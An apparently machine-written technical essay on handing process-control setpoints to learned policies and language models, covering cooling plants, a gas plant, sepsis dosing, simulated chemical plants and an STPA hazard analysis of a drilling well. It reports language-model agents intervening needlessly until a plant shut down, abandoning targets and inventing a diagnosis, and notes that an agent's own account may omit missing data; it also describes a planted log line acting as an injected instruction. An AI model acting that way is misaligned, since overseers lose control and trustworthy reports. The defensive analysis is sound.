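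The 40 percent in the title is the reduction in energy used for cooling. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day of testing, in which the savings appeared when the software was switched on and disappeared when it was switched off. The improvement of around 30 percent reported after the 2018 move to direct control is in energy per unit of cooling, and it comes from a longer period and a deliberately narrower operating range. The two figures are therefore not grounds for concluding that direct control saved less.

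Gamble and Gao discuss only AI when they describe direct control, but they do list features that an advisory system needs less. The program estimates its confidence in every possible action and discards those in which it has low confidence. If the program violates a safety constraint, control moves automatically and smoothly to a neutral state.

The label "reinforcement learning" came from other sources. In 2018 Lazic and colleagues, also at Google, applied it to their own model predictive controller but described DeepMind's work as a machine learning approach. In 2022 a team that included DeepMind staff published a reinforcement learning algorithm and called it similar to the one in Google's data centres. The term is defensible because the data centre software learned from the results of its own control. But in operation it compared candidate actions using learned predictions, so it is closely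 related to the predictive optimiser. Asking how a product picks each value is therefore more informative than asking whether it uses reinforcement learning.

### The live tests in two commercial buildings

That later publication, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), discloses far more than the announcements. It describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The program controlled the plant that chills water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and set 12 values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps in use. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

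The team had no accurate simulator, so they started offline, with less than a year of records from the existing rule-based controller. They met the same problem as the server-floor team: the old rules had made the same choices so often that the networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather, without using the settings. The forecasts still looked accurate on the records but were useless for comparing settings. The team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as whether predicted energy use rises when too many chillers run at low load. They also chose the networks' inputs by hand and eventually trained only on data the program had gathered while in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

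Each decision then had four steps:

1. The program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed every limit on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on other measurements over the next 15 minutes.
3. The program discarded combinations predicted to break a limit on those measurements, leaving a wider margin where the ten networks disagreed.
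4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, again marking down uncertain predictions. In 5 percent of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain one instead, in order to learn.

This procedure's distinction between limits on settings and limits on measurements is worth copying into any specification. The program could guarantee the 59 limits on settings because it controlled the settings directly. Meeting the 24 limits on measurements, such as the temperature of the water supply, depended on a forecast being right. The same distinction applies to the constructed well, where a program can guarantee never to request more than 30 bar of back pressure but not that the pressure at the bottom will stay below 480 bar, because that also depends on the mud, the pumps and the rock.

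Writing the limits down was hard because building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they supplied contradicted each other, and at times no permitted combination of settings was left. The program returned control to the old rules when that happened, or when it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either DeepMind's team or the building's control provider could also switch it off, but only a person at Trane could switch it on again after a manual shutdown.

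To measure savings, the team alternated daily between the program and the old controller for three months at each site. They ignored the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The program used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

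This is good evidence of lower energy use, because the comparison was live and the old controller had been tuned before the test. It is much weaker evidence for more dangerous processes, because a failed forecast in an office building only makes people uncomfortable for a while. The learning method also tries uncertain settings in 5 percent of decisions, or about 14 experiments a day, which nobody should allow on a well with 8.5 bar to spare.

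### The gas plant at Fadhili

Delegation has since gone further at a more hazardous site, the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine. These agents are not language models but policies learned with a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

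Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated them before connecting them to the control system, where the plant's existing safety functions remained available. It introduced the agents in three phases, covering more of the unit each time. Training on a simulator avoids experiments on live equipment, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator represents the plant.

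The company reports 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, around 5 percent less electricity, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions by operators. It describes these as initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The announcement omits the reward, the limits, the length of the trial and the basis for comparison. It also contains no safety data on how often the agents approached or broke a limit, how often the safety functions stepped in, or how the agents behaved when a sensor failed. Another plant's owner would need these data most, because acid gas commonly contains hydrogen sulphide, which is lethal at low concentrations. The fall in manual interventions is no substitute, since operators may have intervened less because the process was steadier or because they had stopped watching so closely. Fadhili shows that a major company was willing to let learned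 policies control such a unit, but a prospective buyer should ask Yokogawa for the missing information.

### Sepsis doses and an objective that leaves something out

In sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, blood pressure can collapse. Doctors respond with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs. The AI Clinician is a learned policy that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors.

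*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a program trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. Its developers divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups, and had the program suggest doses of fluid and the vasopressor noradrenaline for each block.

The program's reward depended on whether the patient survived. A better goal is hard to imagine, but survival is a poor measure of any single dose. A patient's stay may include dozens of decisions and only one outcome, so a reckless dose that happened to precede a recovery can look like a good one. The groups add to the problem, because two patients in the same group receive the same suggestion even if they differ in ways the records omit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the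 example of fluid loss that nobody can record. This gap in the data might lead software to advise more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested the program against four hazards that the team had defined from expert opinion and earlier research. For three of them, the program recommended hazardous treatment less often than the doctors in the records had given it. For the fourth, the difference was not statistically significant. The program still made some hazardous recommendations. The team then added safety terms to the reward and retrained the program. The new version was safer by the team's measures and performed no worse overall.

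So stating the hazards explicitly helped, and in this case it had little downside. But the safety terms are part of the reward, so they discourage hazardous doses without ruling them out. The whole comparison also used old records, in which no patient received the doses that the program preferred.

Later work makes the choice of safety terms look harder. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used unsafe recommendations designed so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists confirmed them. The paper acknowledges that sepsis has no agreed correct dose. A program that improves on current practice must sometimes disagree with doctors, who then have to tell a better recommendation from a harmful one, possibly without an explanation. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance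 and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. It supports using such software to advise doctors, and calls for stronger evidence before the software acts unsupervised.

### Language models in the control room

Drilling companies are already being offered "agents", but the word covers several technologies. In mid-2024, Whiteside reported in *eDrilling kicks off ambitious R&D project leveraging agentic AI* (2024) that the software company eDrilling was developing an AI drilling agent to adjust values such as the force on the drill bit and the speed at which pipe moves in and out of the well. The agent would combine physics-based models, simulators and reinforcement learning, and customers would decide how much autonomy to give it. eDrilling aimed to have a full product in about two and a half years. The article doesn't mention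 a language model. *TADI* (2026) does use one, to coordinate software tools that analyze wellsite data, but the model doesn't control a choke.

Language models have also controlled equipment directly in experiments. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model received sensor readings at each step and output a thermostat or fan setting. More recent designs usually place the model above conventional controllers, where it can change setpoints but cannot move valves. Three closed-loop studies from 2026 tested this arrangement on simulated chemical plants.

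In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes, and an MPC optimiser carried them out. When the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating conditions, the accumulated error was at most about 36 percent of the error with the optimiser alone. When the column had to hold steady against a disturbance, adding the language model made the error about ten times larger. Rosenthal concludes that MPC should remain the default for routine control.

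*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested four configurations of language models on a standard simulated plant. The plant hit an emergency shutdown limit three times in 156 runs. On the same problems, it never hit a limit under the full set of conventional controls or under a script of nine simple rules. It also produced more under conventional control. The models' typical fault was intervening unnecessarily, which they did in 40 of the 60 runs where the right course was to do nothing. In one of these, a model made five changes, each acceptable by itself, that together drained a vessel until the plant shut down.

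*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) reports the most favourable result. It simulated 20 equipment faults, 18 of which stopped the plant if nobody responded. Three of the four language models tested reduced the number of stops to between five and eight when their proposals were checked. The fourth and smallest model allowed 13 stops with no checks, seven when fixed rules screened its proposals, and 15 when a language model screened them. A second language model evidently cannot replace fixed rules, at least at that size.

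None of these tests used the strongest models now available, so the error rates will soon be out of date. The more durable finding is that small changes in wording can alter what a model pursues. In Rosenthal's test, the model abandoned the product specification in six runs out of ten, and adding one line to its instructions reduced that to zero. Alhazmi's main model left a product 13.6 percentage points off its required composition because the summary it received listed the target and the measurement but not the gap between them. Adding the gap to the summary cut the error to 0.2 points. For a language-model agent, the instructions and the plant summary are part of the objective, and an engineer should control changes to them as strictly as changes to a formula.

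Language models also have faults that other control software lacks. They can invent facts, which is one reason the joint agency guidance advises against using them for safety decisions. In one of Alhazmi's runs, a model correctly diagnosed a change in the raw material, then changed its diagnosis to a loss of supply that had not happened. The changes it made in response shut down the plant.

Language models' outputs also vary between runs. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) reports 21 sessions in which language models tuned a simulation of granular material. No two sessions ran alike, although the final values agreed. This variation is acceptable when tuning a simulation, because only the end result counts. But a well passes through every intermediate pressure, so the route taken to 27 bar can determine whether the rock fails.

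Another weakness is that an agent that reads shift logs, emails or equipment manuals may treat a sentence in them as an instruction. If someone writes "hold back pressure at 27 bar until further notice" in a log during a pipe connection, and the agent still obeys it after the pumps restart, the pressure rises to 480.5 bar. An attacker could also plant such a sentence. A fixed law does not take text as input, so this cannot happen to it.

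Operators also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work, because the model generates that account in the same way it generates its proposals. On a rig, an agent might report that it had adjusted the choke for the new mud without mentioning that the mud measurements never arrived. Evidence of what an agent did should come from the control system's records.

### Letting the model draft the problem

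A language model is most useful for turning needs that people express in words into mathematics, which it can do without choosing the operating values. In *AI Control Scientist* (2026), language-model agents translate an engineer's written requirements into a process model and constraints, propose a controller, and call conventional numerical software to tune it. The system then tests the result in a closed-loop simulation.

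*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, in which a language model plans how to recover from a fault while the plant is running and separate software checks every proposal before it reaches the equipment. This suits faults that nobody has written a procedure for, but it makes safety depend on a new check each time. The approach also takes time. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) points to the variable delays of cloud-hosted models and investigates a smaller model instead. A 20-second wait while the pumps are stopping would use up 4 of the constructed well's 8.5 bar of margin.

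When the model drafts the problem and a conventional optimiser solves it, the delay and most of the variation come before the operation starts. Suppose the driller writes, "We lost mud at 478 bar last night, so keep clear of that during connections." The model drafts a lower limit of 463 bar, an upper limit of 475 and a target midway between them, at 469. An engineer reviews and approves the three numbers. The optimiser then calculates the back pressure, 15.5 bar with the pumps on and 27.5 with them off, and gives the same answer every time it receives the same readings.

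The draft can still be wrong. If the model misreads 478 as 487 and sets the upper limit at 484, the target becomes 473.5 bar. The optimiser will hold that pressure, 4.5 bar below the point where the rock gave way, and will allow anything up to 484. But the engineer has a chance to catch the mistake by comparing the 484 with the driller's 478 before the choke moves. A limit that the model left out is harder to spot, so the engineer should check each draft against a standing list of the limits that every well needs.

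## Finding how a delegated value can cause harm

A standing list of limits covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. Suppose the constructed well has a weak layer of rock halfway down, which breaks at 245 bar, and nobody has put it on the list. While the pumps run, the pressure at that depth is 241.75 bar, made up of 220.75 from the mud above, 6 from friction and 15 from the choke. When the pumps stop, the program raises the back pressure to 27 bar, as it should, and the bottom of the well stays at 468.5 bar. But halfway down, the pressure loses only 6 bar from friction and gains 12 from the choke, so it rises to 247.75 bar and the layer breaks.

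No part has failed in this example, so engineers who search only for broken parts will miss the problem. The gauges are accurate, the choke moves as commanded and the program meets its target. *Influx while drilling with a Managed Pressure Drilling Unit in use*, a presentation from the Norwegian offshore industry association Offshore Norge, warns that managed pressure drilling raises the pressure in the open part of the hole, and tells crews to know where they are applying that pressure.

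### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by breaking a system down on paper. In failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the components one by one, asking how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. With either method, they can estimate a probability for each failure and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system.

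Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that analysing components separately works only if they behave the same way together as they do apart, and if feedback between them doesn't matter. Those assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical systems, but they fit poorly with software that sets a value, reads the result and then sets the next.

In one example of a delegated choice, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed, which apparently nobody on the test knew. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. In another example, sensors on the legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced false touchdown signals as the legs unfolded. Such signals were expected, but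 the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Some older methods can find more than failures. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from deviations such as "more pressure", and a team that applied it at every depth could find the weak layer. But a team looking for deviations from the intended value may not question the value itself.

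### Analysing the well with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and then for reasons why a controller, which can be a program or a person, might give them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements, interactions between systems and human error among the causes the method can reveal.

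The first step is to name the losses and the hazards. Losses are the outcomes to prevent, such as deaths or a ruined well. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if other conditions are unfavourable. The constructed well has two main hazards, which can occur anywhere in the open hole: pressure below the pore pressure and pressure above the fracture pressure. The analysis should therefore include the rock halfway down.

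In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For the well, commands run from the driller through the program and the choke controller to the choke, and readings return to the program and the driller's screen. The supplier's engineer who adjusts the hydraulic model also belongs in the diagram, even if they are on land.

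The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types. A controller can withhold a command needed for safety, give an unsafe one, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Training slides published by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, apply these types to a chemical reactor. One unsafe action is the computer closing the water valve while the catalyst valve is open. The analyst has to record the circumstances as well as the command, because closing the valve may be harmless at other times.

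For the well, the command "open the choke" lowers the back pressure. Each type yields at least one unsafe control action:

| Type | What the program does | Well-bottom pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Leaves the back pressure at 27 bar after the pumps restart | 480.5 bar | The rock breaks |
| Given when unsafe | Opens the choke to 15 bar while the pumps are off | 456.5 bar | Fluid enters the well |
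| Mistimed | Starts opening the choke 45 seconds before the pumps restart | 459.5 bar | Fluid enters the well |
| Continued too long | Keeps opening the choke, with the pumps on, until the back pressure is 5 bar | 458.5 bar | Fluid enters the well |

The figure for the mistimed command assumes that the back pressure falls by 0.2 bar per second. The company can turn each row into a requirement. The row for the mistimed command, for example, could become a rule that the program must not start opening the choke until mud is moving.

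The fourth step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A good place to start is the controller's process model, the representation of the process that it uses to calculate its commands. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* notes that accidents often happen when this model is wrong. For the choke program, the process model includes the state of the pumps, the friction figure and the latest back-pressure reading.

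### A gauge that reads 10 bar too high

One wrong reading is enough to make the program open the choke too far. Suppose the pumps are on, the well is at 468.5 bar and the back-pressure gauge starts to read 10 bar too high. The true back pressure is 15 bar, but the gauge shows 25. The program calculates a pressure of 478.5 bar at the bottom and opens the choke until the gauge returns to 15. The true back pressure is then only 5 bar:

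441.5 + 12 + 5 = 458.5 bar

That is 1.5 bar below the pore pressure, so fluid enters the well. The screen still shows 15 bar at the choke and a calculated 468.5 bar at the bottom, the same values as before the fault. The driller may see a brief spike if the gauge jumps by 10 bar at once, but if it drifts by that much over an hour, the pressure display may never look unusual.

If the gauge read 10 bar too low, the well pressure would rise to 478.5 bar, which is uncomfortably close to the fracture pressure but still below it. If it read more than 8.5 bar too high, fluid would enter the well. The choke would also be further open than usual, the pump pressure would drop, and more mud would come out of the well than went in. A useful scenario therefore includes who would see these signs and how soon.

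A very similar incident happened on the drilling rig Mærsk Gallant. *Automatisering og autonome systemer* (Johnsen, Holen and colleagues, 2020), a review by Sintef for Norway's regulator, recounts the investigation. The crew was using managed pressure drilling equipment to test the pore pressure when a sensor just upstream of the choke began to read too high, and the automatic choke opened. About 12 cubic metres of fluid entered the well.

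The driller noticed that the pump pressure and the pressure measured near the drill bit were both falling, and closed a valve in the blowout preventer, but it leaked. The crew on the drill floor then decided that certain valves on the equipment sealing the top of the well should stay shut, but that equipment's operator did not get the message and opened one by hand. A tank overflowed and the crew did not understand why. After several more valve movements, the driller regained control by closing another part of the blowout preventer.

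The investigators listed poor installation of the sensor's cable among the root causes. But three sensors in the pressure-control equipment disagreed without setting off an alarm, which Johnsen and colleagues take as a sign that the equipment needed a more robust algorithm. Extra sensors protect a well only if software or a person compares their readings and acts on a disagreement. The crew had also allowed a second pressure reduction before clearing out the fluid that entered the well during the first. Johnsen and colleagues criticise the investigators for not asking why so many things contributed to one event.

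Similar sensor faults have occurred elsewhere. An industry alert that Napier-Sewell (2020) reprints in *Well Control Event in Exploration Drilling using MPD* describes the failure of a rig's only back-pressure sensor. The automated choke opened fully, and 800 litres of fluid entered the well. The alert recommends at least three sensors and a voting system that identifies and excludes a faulty one. Voting would not help if all three shared the fault, for example through a common power supply. In aviation, Boeing's MCAS flight-control software also acted on a false sensor reading.

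### A choke that doesn't follow its commands

The choke may fail to apply a value even when the program has chosen the right one. An alert from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, which Napier-Sewell (2026) reprints in *Lessons Learned*, describes a crew that was slowing the pumps to close the well and investigate blocked pressure relief valves. The pressure slightly overshot its target, and the operator adjusted the setpoint. An electrical interlock then tripped, and attempts to reset it failed. The well was losing pressure, so the driller sealed it with the blowout preventer.

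The back pressure had fallen to 56 bar, and the crew later pumped it back up to about 108. The alert gives the pressure in the well as an equivalent mud density relative to water, which fell from 1.96 to 1.83. The predicted pore pressure was 1.89 on the same scale. If the drop in density corresponds to the 52 bar of lost back pressure, the pressure in the well was roughly 24 bar below the predicted pore pressure at its lowest. It stayed below the pore pressure for six or seven minutes. No fluid entered the well, but only because it had not exposed any permeable rock. In STPA's terms, the hazard occurred without the loss, so a record of losses alone would have omitted the event.

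The investigators found two loose fuses. They also found that the chokes would open on a fault, although the request had been for chokes that stay in position. The alert is slightly inconsistent. According to its summary, the chokes opened, but according to its event log, the interlock held one of them in place.

The difference matters because a choke that stays in position is not necessarily safe either. The pressure drop across a fixed opening falls roughly with the square of the flow. If the choke in the constructed well froze at its normal position and the pumps then slowed to half speed, the back pressure would fall from 15 bar to less than 4. With 6 bar of friction left, the bottom pressure would be about 451 bar, well below the pore pressure. A choke that closed on a fault would help hold pressure with the pumps off, but with the pumps on it would block the returning mud and could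 break the rock.

An ordinary failure analysis can find a loose fuse and a choke that opens when it loses power. STPA also requires checking each possible failure position against each state of the pumps. For this well, none of the three positions is safe in every pump state, so the company can't solve the problem by ordering "fail-safe" chokes.

### Model inputs and calibration

A wrong friction value in the model moves the choke just as a wrong gauge reading does. For *Use of models in drilling*, another Sintef study for the regulator, Ottermo, Onshus and Bjørkevoll (2023) interviewed 20 people from oil companies, drilling companies and vendors. They report that the hydraulic model often limits accuracy in managed pressure drilling. Complex models need specialists to set up and calibrate them, and much of the complexity adds little accuracy, because the well keeps changing and there are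 too few measurements to track the changes. A simpler model that recalibrates itself during drilling can do as well, provided the sensors and data links are intact.

That proviso is crucial because recalibration can hide a sensor fault. In the example of the gauge that reads 10 bar too high, a second gauge near the drill bit might correctly measure 458.5 bar while the model calculates 468.5. If the calibration routine corrects the difference by adjusting friction, it cuts the friction figure from 12 bar to 2. The program then raises the back pressure until the faulty gauge shows 25 bar, when the true value is 15. The well returns to 468.5 bar and the model's result matches the gauge near the bit, so the problem seems to have gone away.

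The problem returns at the next pipe connection. With the pumps off, the program targets 27 bar on the faulty gauge, but the true back pressure is 17 bar and the pressure at the bottom is again 458.5 bar. Many gauges near the bit send their readings as pulses through the moving mud, so the crew may get no live reading from the bottom until the pumps restart. A review of only the data recorded during drilling would show the well on target and the model freshly calibrated.

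Ottermo and colleagues therefore stress finding the cause of a mismatch, and first ruling out faults in the sensors and data transmission, before correcting the model. In an STPA diagram, the calibration routine is itself a controller. One of its commands is "lower the friction figure", which analysts can examine for the same four types of unsafe control action as "open the choke".

Simple data checks offer limited protection. Some of the companies use algorithms that discard physically impossible jumps or test whether a calculated value falls within a fixed range. Ottermo and colleagues point out that fixed ranges generally don't work for surface pressure in managed pressure drilling, because it should change with the pump rate. For the constructed well, a permitted range of 10 to 30 bar would accept 27 bar with the pumps on, which breaks the rock. It would also accept the 15 bar from the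 faulty gauge. A separate, simple algorithm could compare the back pressure with the pump rate, but there was no example of one in use in the interviews.

Small changes to data can matter as much as faults. Interviewees warned that changing the resolution of a data point could have serious effects elsewhere in the chain. If a pressure signal changes from steps of 0.1 bar to steps of 5 bar, the program could receive a reading of 15 bar for any pressure from 12.5 to 17.5 bar. No sensor has broken, and the person who made the change may not know that a choke depends on the signal.

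Limits can depend on a model too. On one automated system in Norwegian waters, software continuously updates the setpoints for drilling speed and for moving pipe, along with the controllers' operating envelopes. If a value and its limit both come from the same wrong figure, the limit shifts with the error and doesn't catch it.

Manual drilling has its own risks, so these problems are not an argument for going back to it. Ottermo and colleagues note that entering data by hand often causes errors, and that conventional drilling right up to the limits can be more dangerous than drilling with models. They also found that models are more accurate and reliable than people within the conditions they were designed and tested for, but much worse than people at handling surprises.

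### Several controllers on one well

The companies in the Sintef interviews each used from a few to just over 20 models, and often owned only a few of them. This makes it hard to keep an overview, and developers who improve one function can inadvertently disturb another.

In the constructed well, a second program might control how fast the rig pulls pipe out of the hole. Pulling pipe lowers the pressure beneath it, as pulling up a plunger does. Suppose the supplier of that program lets it lower the pressure by up to 5 bar, and the supplier of the choke program accepts an error of up to 5 bar. Either is acceptable alone, because the well has 8.5 bar to spare. Together they can lower the pressure by 10 bar, to 458.5 bar. If each supplier analyses only its own product, both analyses will be correct, but neither will include this combination. The company in charge of the well has to draw one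 control structure for both programs and divide the 8.5 bar between them.

People are controllers in the same diagram. When an operator on Mærsk Gallant opened a valve against the drill floor's decision, one controller's command defeated another's. According to Johnsen and colleagues, managed pressure drilling usually brings extra companies onto a rig, and their staff typically sit in separate containers and talk to the driller by radio, sometimes on different channels. If the diagram has an arrow marked "radio" between two people, the analyst should ask what happens if the message doesn't arrive.

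People also change how they work once an automatic system is in place. Ottermo and colleagues describe the floor saver, a backup that stops hoisting equipment before it hits the drill floor. Crews often rely on it to stop the equipment in normal operation, which removes the human check. A company that analysed the floor saver as a backup to the crew would be counting a check that no longer existed.

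### Conditions outside the model's data

Even if every gauge is accurate and the programs are well coordinated, the process may have changed into something the model doesn't describe. The model of the constructed well assumes plain mud. If gas gets in and makes the mud column 2 percent lighter on average, the column loses 8.8 of its 441.5 bar. The true pressure at the bottom falls to 459.7 bar, slightly below the pore pressure, while the program still calculates 468.5 bar. More gas then enters and makes the column even lighter. Analysts who examine the components one at a time have no obvious place to record this feedback loop, because it involves the rock, the mud and the model.

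The Offshore Norge presentation describes a real well that changed in a different way. The crew was losing mud into weak rock and lowered the pressure-control system's setpoint to limit the losses. Later some of the mud flowed back out of the rock, an effect called ballooning, which looks like fluid entering from a reservoir. In one test, 25 barrels of mud went into the well and 16 came back. When the crew resumed pumping, the well began gaining about 30 barrels an hour. The crew closed it in, found the pipe stuck and eventually had to cut the pipe and plug the hole.

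The case shows how the same measurement can come to mean something else, though the presentation reports no software error and so is not evidence that a program chose badly. A program built for an intact well may treat returning mud as an influx and raise the back pressure, which pushes more mud into the weak rock. If engineers set it to ignore ballooning, it may ignore a real influx. Two of the presentation's lessons are that the returning flow can contain more than mud, and that companies should define when managed pressure drilling may and may not be used to handle an unstable well. If the decision is delegated to a program, the operating envelope should include those conditions.

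### Probabilities and imagination

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider this sound because software does not fail at random the way a worn bearing does. They also show how misleading probabilities can be with the example of a manufacturer that calculated that cells in an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

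An owner with 60 scenarios and money to deal with 20 has to choose. The owner can rank them by severity or by how many things must go wrong together. The gauge scenario needs only one fault, whereas the scenario with two programs on the same well needs both to use up their allowances at the same moment. Failure rates do exist for fuses, cables and gauges, and they are worth using. The Mærsk Gallant and loose-fuse incidents both began with a physical fault, so a company should keep its failure analysis and add STPA to it.

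Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and many of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so a buyer should treat the claim with some caution. Even if STPA finds more scenarios than other methods, it may still miss some.

The number of scenarios an analysis finds depends on the people doing it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. A formal structure helps with combinations of things already in the diagram, but much less with anything left out of it. Ottermo and colleagues likewise found that the hardest part of testing a drilling model is often foreseeing the situations it may encounter.

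Past incidents can suggest ways a delegated value could cause harm, although companies record near misses unevenly. *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, from Havtil, as the Norwegian regulator is now called, offers three "what if" scenarios, including one in which an operator supervises AI-based pressure control. The mix of people taking part in the analysis probably matters more. A programmer may think of a delayed reading and an electrician of a loose fuse, but only someone who knows the rock would point out that the layer halfway down breaks at 245 bar.

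## Limiting what the software can do

Once a company has listed the commands that could damage the well, it needs limits that keep them from reaching the choke. The weakest kind restricts a single value. Stronger kinds depend on the state of the process or override the program, and the strongest is separate equipment that makes the process safe without relying on the program. A plant usually needs several kinds, because each lets through errors that another can stop.

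### Ranges and rates

A range limit sets the lowest and highest values that the equipment will accept. In the building tests by Luo and colleagues, for example, the learned policy could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40 and 52 degrees Fahrenheit. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but it doesn't guarantee the resulting conditions.

The equipment should enforce the range even if the program also does. A limit that exists only in the program can disappear in an update or fail along with the code around it. In the buildings, the site's own control system checked each action for safety and could change it before passing it on.

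Suppose the company in the constructed example sets a floor of 9 bar on the back pressure. With the pumps on, the lowest pressure the program can cause at the bottom of the well is 441.5 + 12 + 9 = 462.5 bar, 2.5 bar above the pore pressure. With the pumps off, the 12 bar of friction is gone, so the same floor lets the pressure fall to 450.5 bar, 9.5 bar below the pore pressure.

A single range of back pressure could cover both pumps on and pumps off, but it would have to be 21 to 24 bar to keep the well at least 2.5 bar above the pore pressure and 2.5 bar below the fracture pressure. Within that range, the program could keep a margin of at most 5.5 bar in each state, compared with 8.5 bar when it can set the back pressure anywhere from 15 to 27 bar.

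A rate limit caps how fast a value can change. In the buildings, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. In the well, a rate limit helps when the faulty flow meter reads zero while the pumps are running. The program responds by raising the back pressure from 15 bar towards 27, and the rock breaks at 26.5. A choke that can add 2 bar per second reaches that pressure in under six seconds. With a cap of 0.3 bar per second, it takes 38 seconds, which gives a person or another program some chance to step in.

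The rock still breaks if nobody acts within those 38 seconds. The cap also can't be set too low, because friction pressure falls by 0.2 bar per second when the pumps stop and a slower choke can't keep up. Neither a range nor a rate limit detects a gauge that drifts by 10 bar over an hour, because the reading stays at 15 bar throughout.

### Limits that follow the process

The floor of 9 bar fails because the right floor depends on the pumps. With the same 2.5 bar of clearance at each end, the limits should be:

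floor = 21 bar − friction

ceiling = 36 bar − friction

| Pumps | Friction | Permitted back pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 bar | 9 to 24 bar |
| Half speed | 6 bar | 15 to 30 bar |
| Off | 0 bar | 21 to 36 bar |

These limits reject 27 bar with the pumps on and 15 bar with them off, the two mistakes that a fixed range of 10 to 30 bar would allow. But they work only if they use the true state of the pumps. If the faulty flow meter also feeds the limits, the ceiling rises to 36 bar when the program commands 27, so the limits allow the command. The limits should therefore take the pump speed from a different sensor. Any error in the friction figure also makes the limits wrong. If thick mud raises the true friction to 20 bar, a back pressure of 24 bar is still within the limits but brings the well to 485.5 bar.

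Limits that depend on the process can become hard to check. One temperature limit in the buildings depended on six other quantities, some of them measurements and others values the managers could change. A rule like that needs its own tests, just as the program it restrains does.

The company also has to decide how to handle a command outside the limits. The easiest option is to replace it with the nearest permitted value, so that 27 bar becomes 24. But the well then stays at 477.5 bar for as long as the fault lasts, and the crew may not know that anything is wrong. It is safer to also sound an alarm whenever a limit changes a command, and to take control away from the program if this keeps happening.

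### A monitor that can overrule the program

Under runtime assurance, a monitor checks where a command would take the process and can take control away from the program if that state is unacceptable. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple fallback controller that they trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. On every cycle, the monitor predicts the state the process would reach before the next check. If the fallback could still keep the process safe from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

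The attraction is that engineers need to prove things only about the monitor and the fallback. The advanced controller can be a learned policy that nobody can read. For the proof to work, they have to define the recoverable set:

R = every state from which the fallback, if it takes over now, keeps the process within its safety limits from then on, whatever happens within the disturbances the designers have allowed for

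A state can be within the safety limits but outside R, like a car that is on the road but too close to a wall to stop in time.

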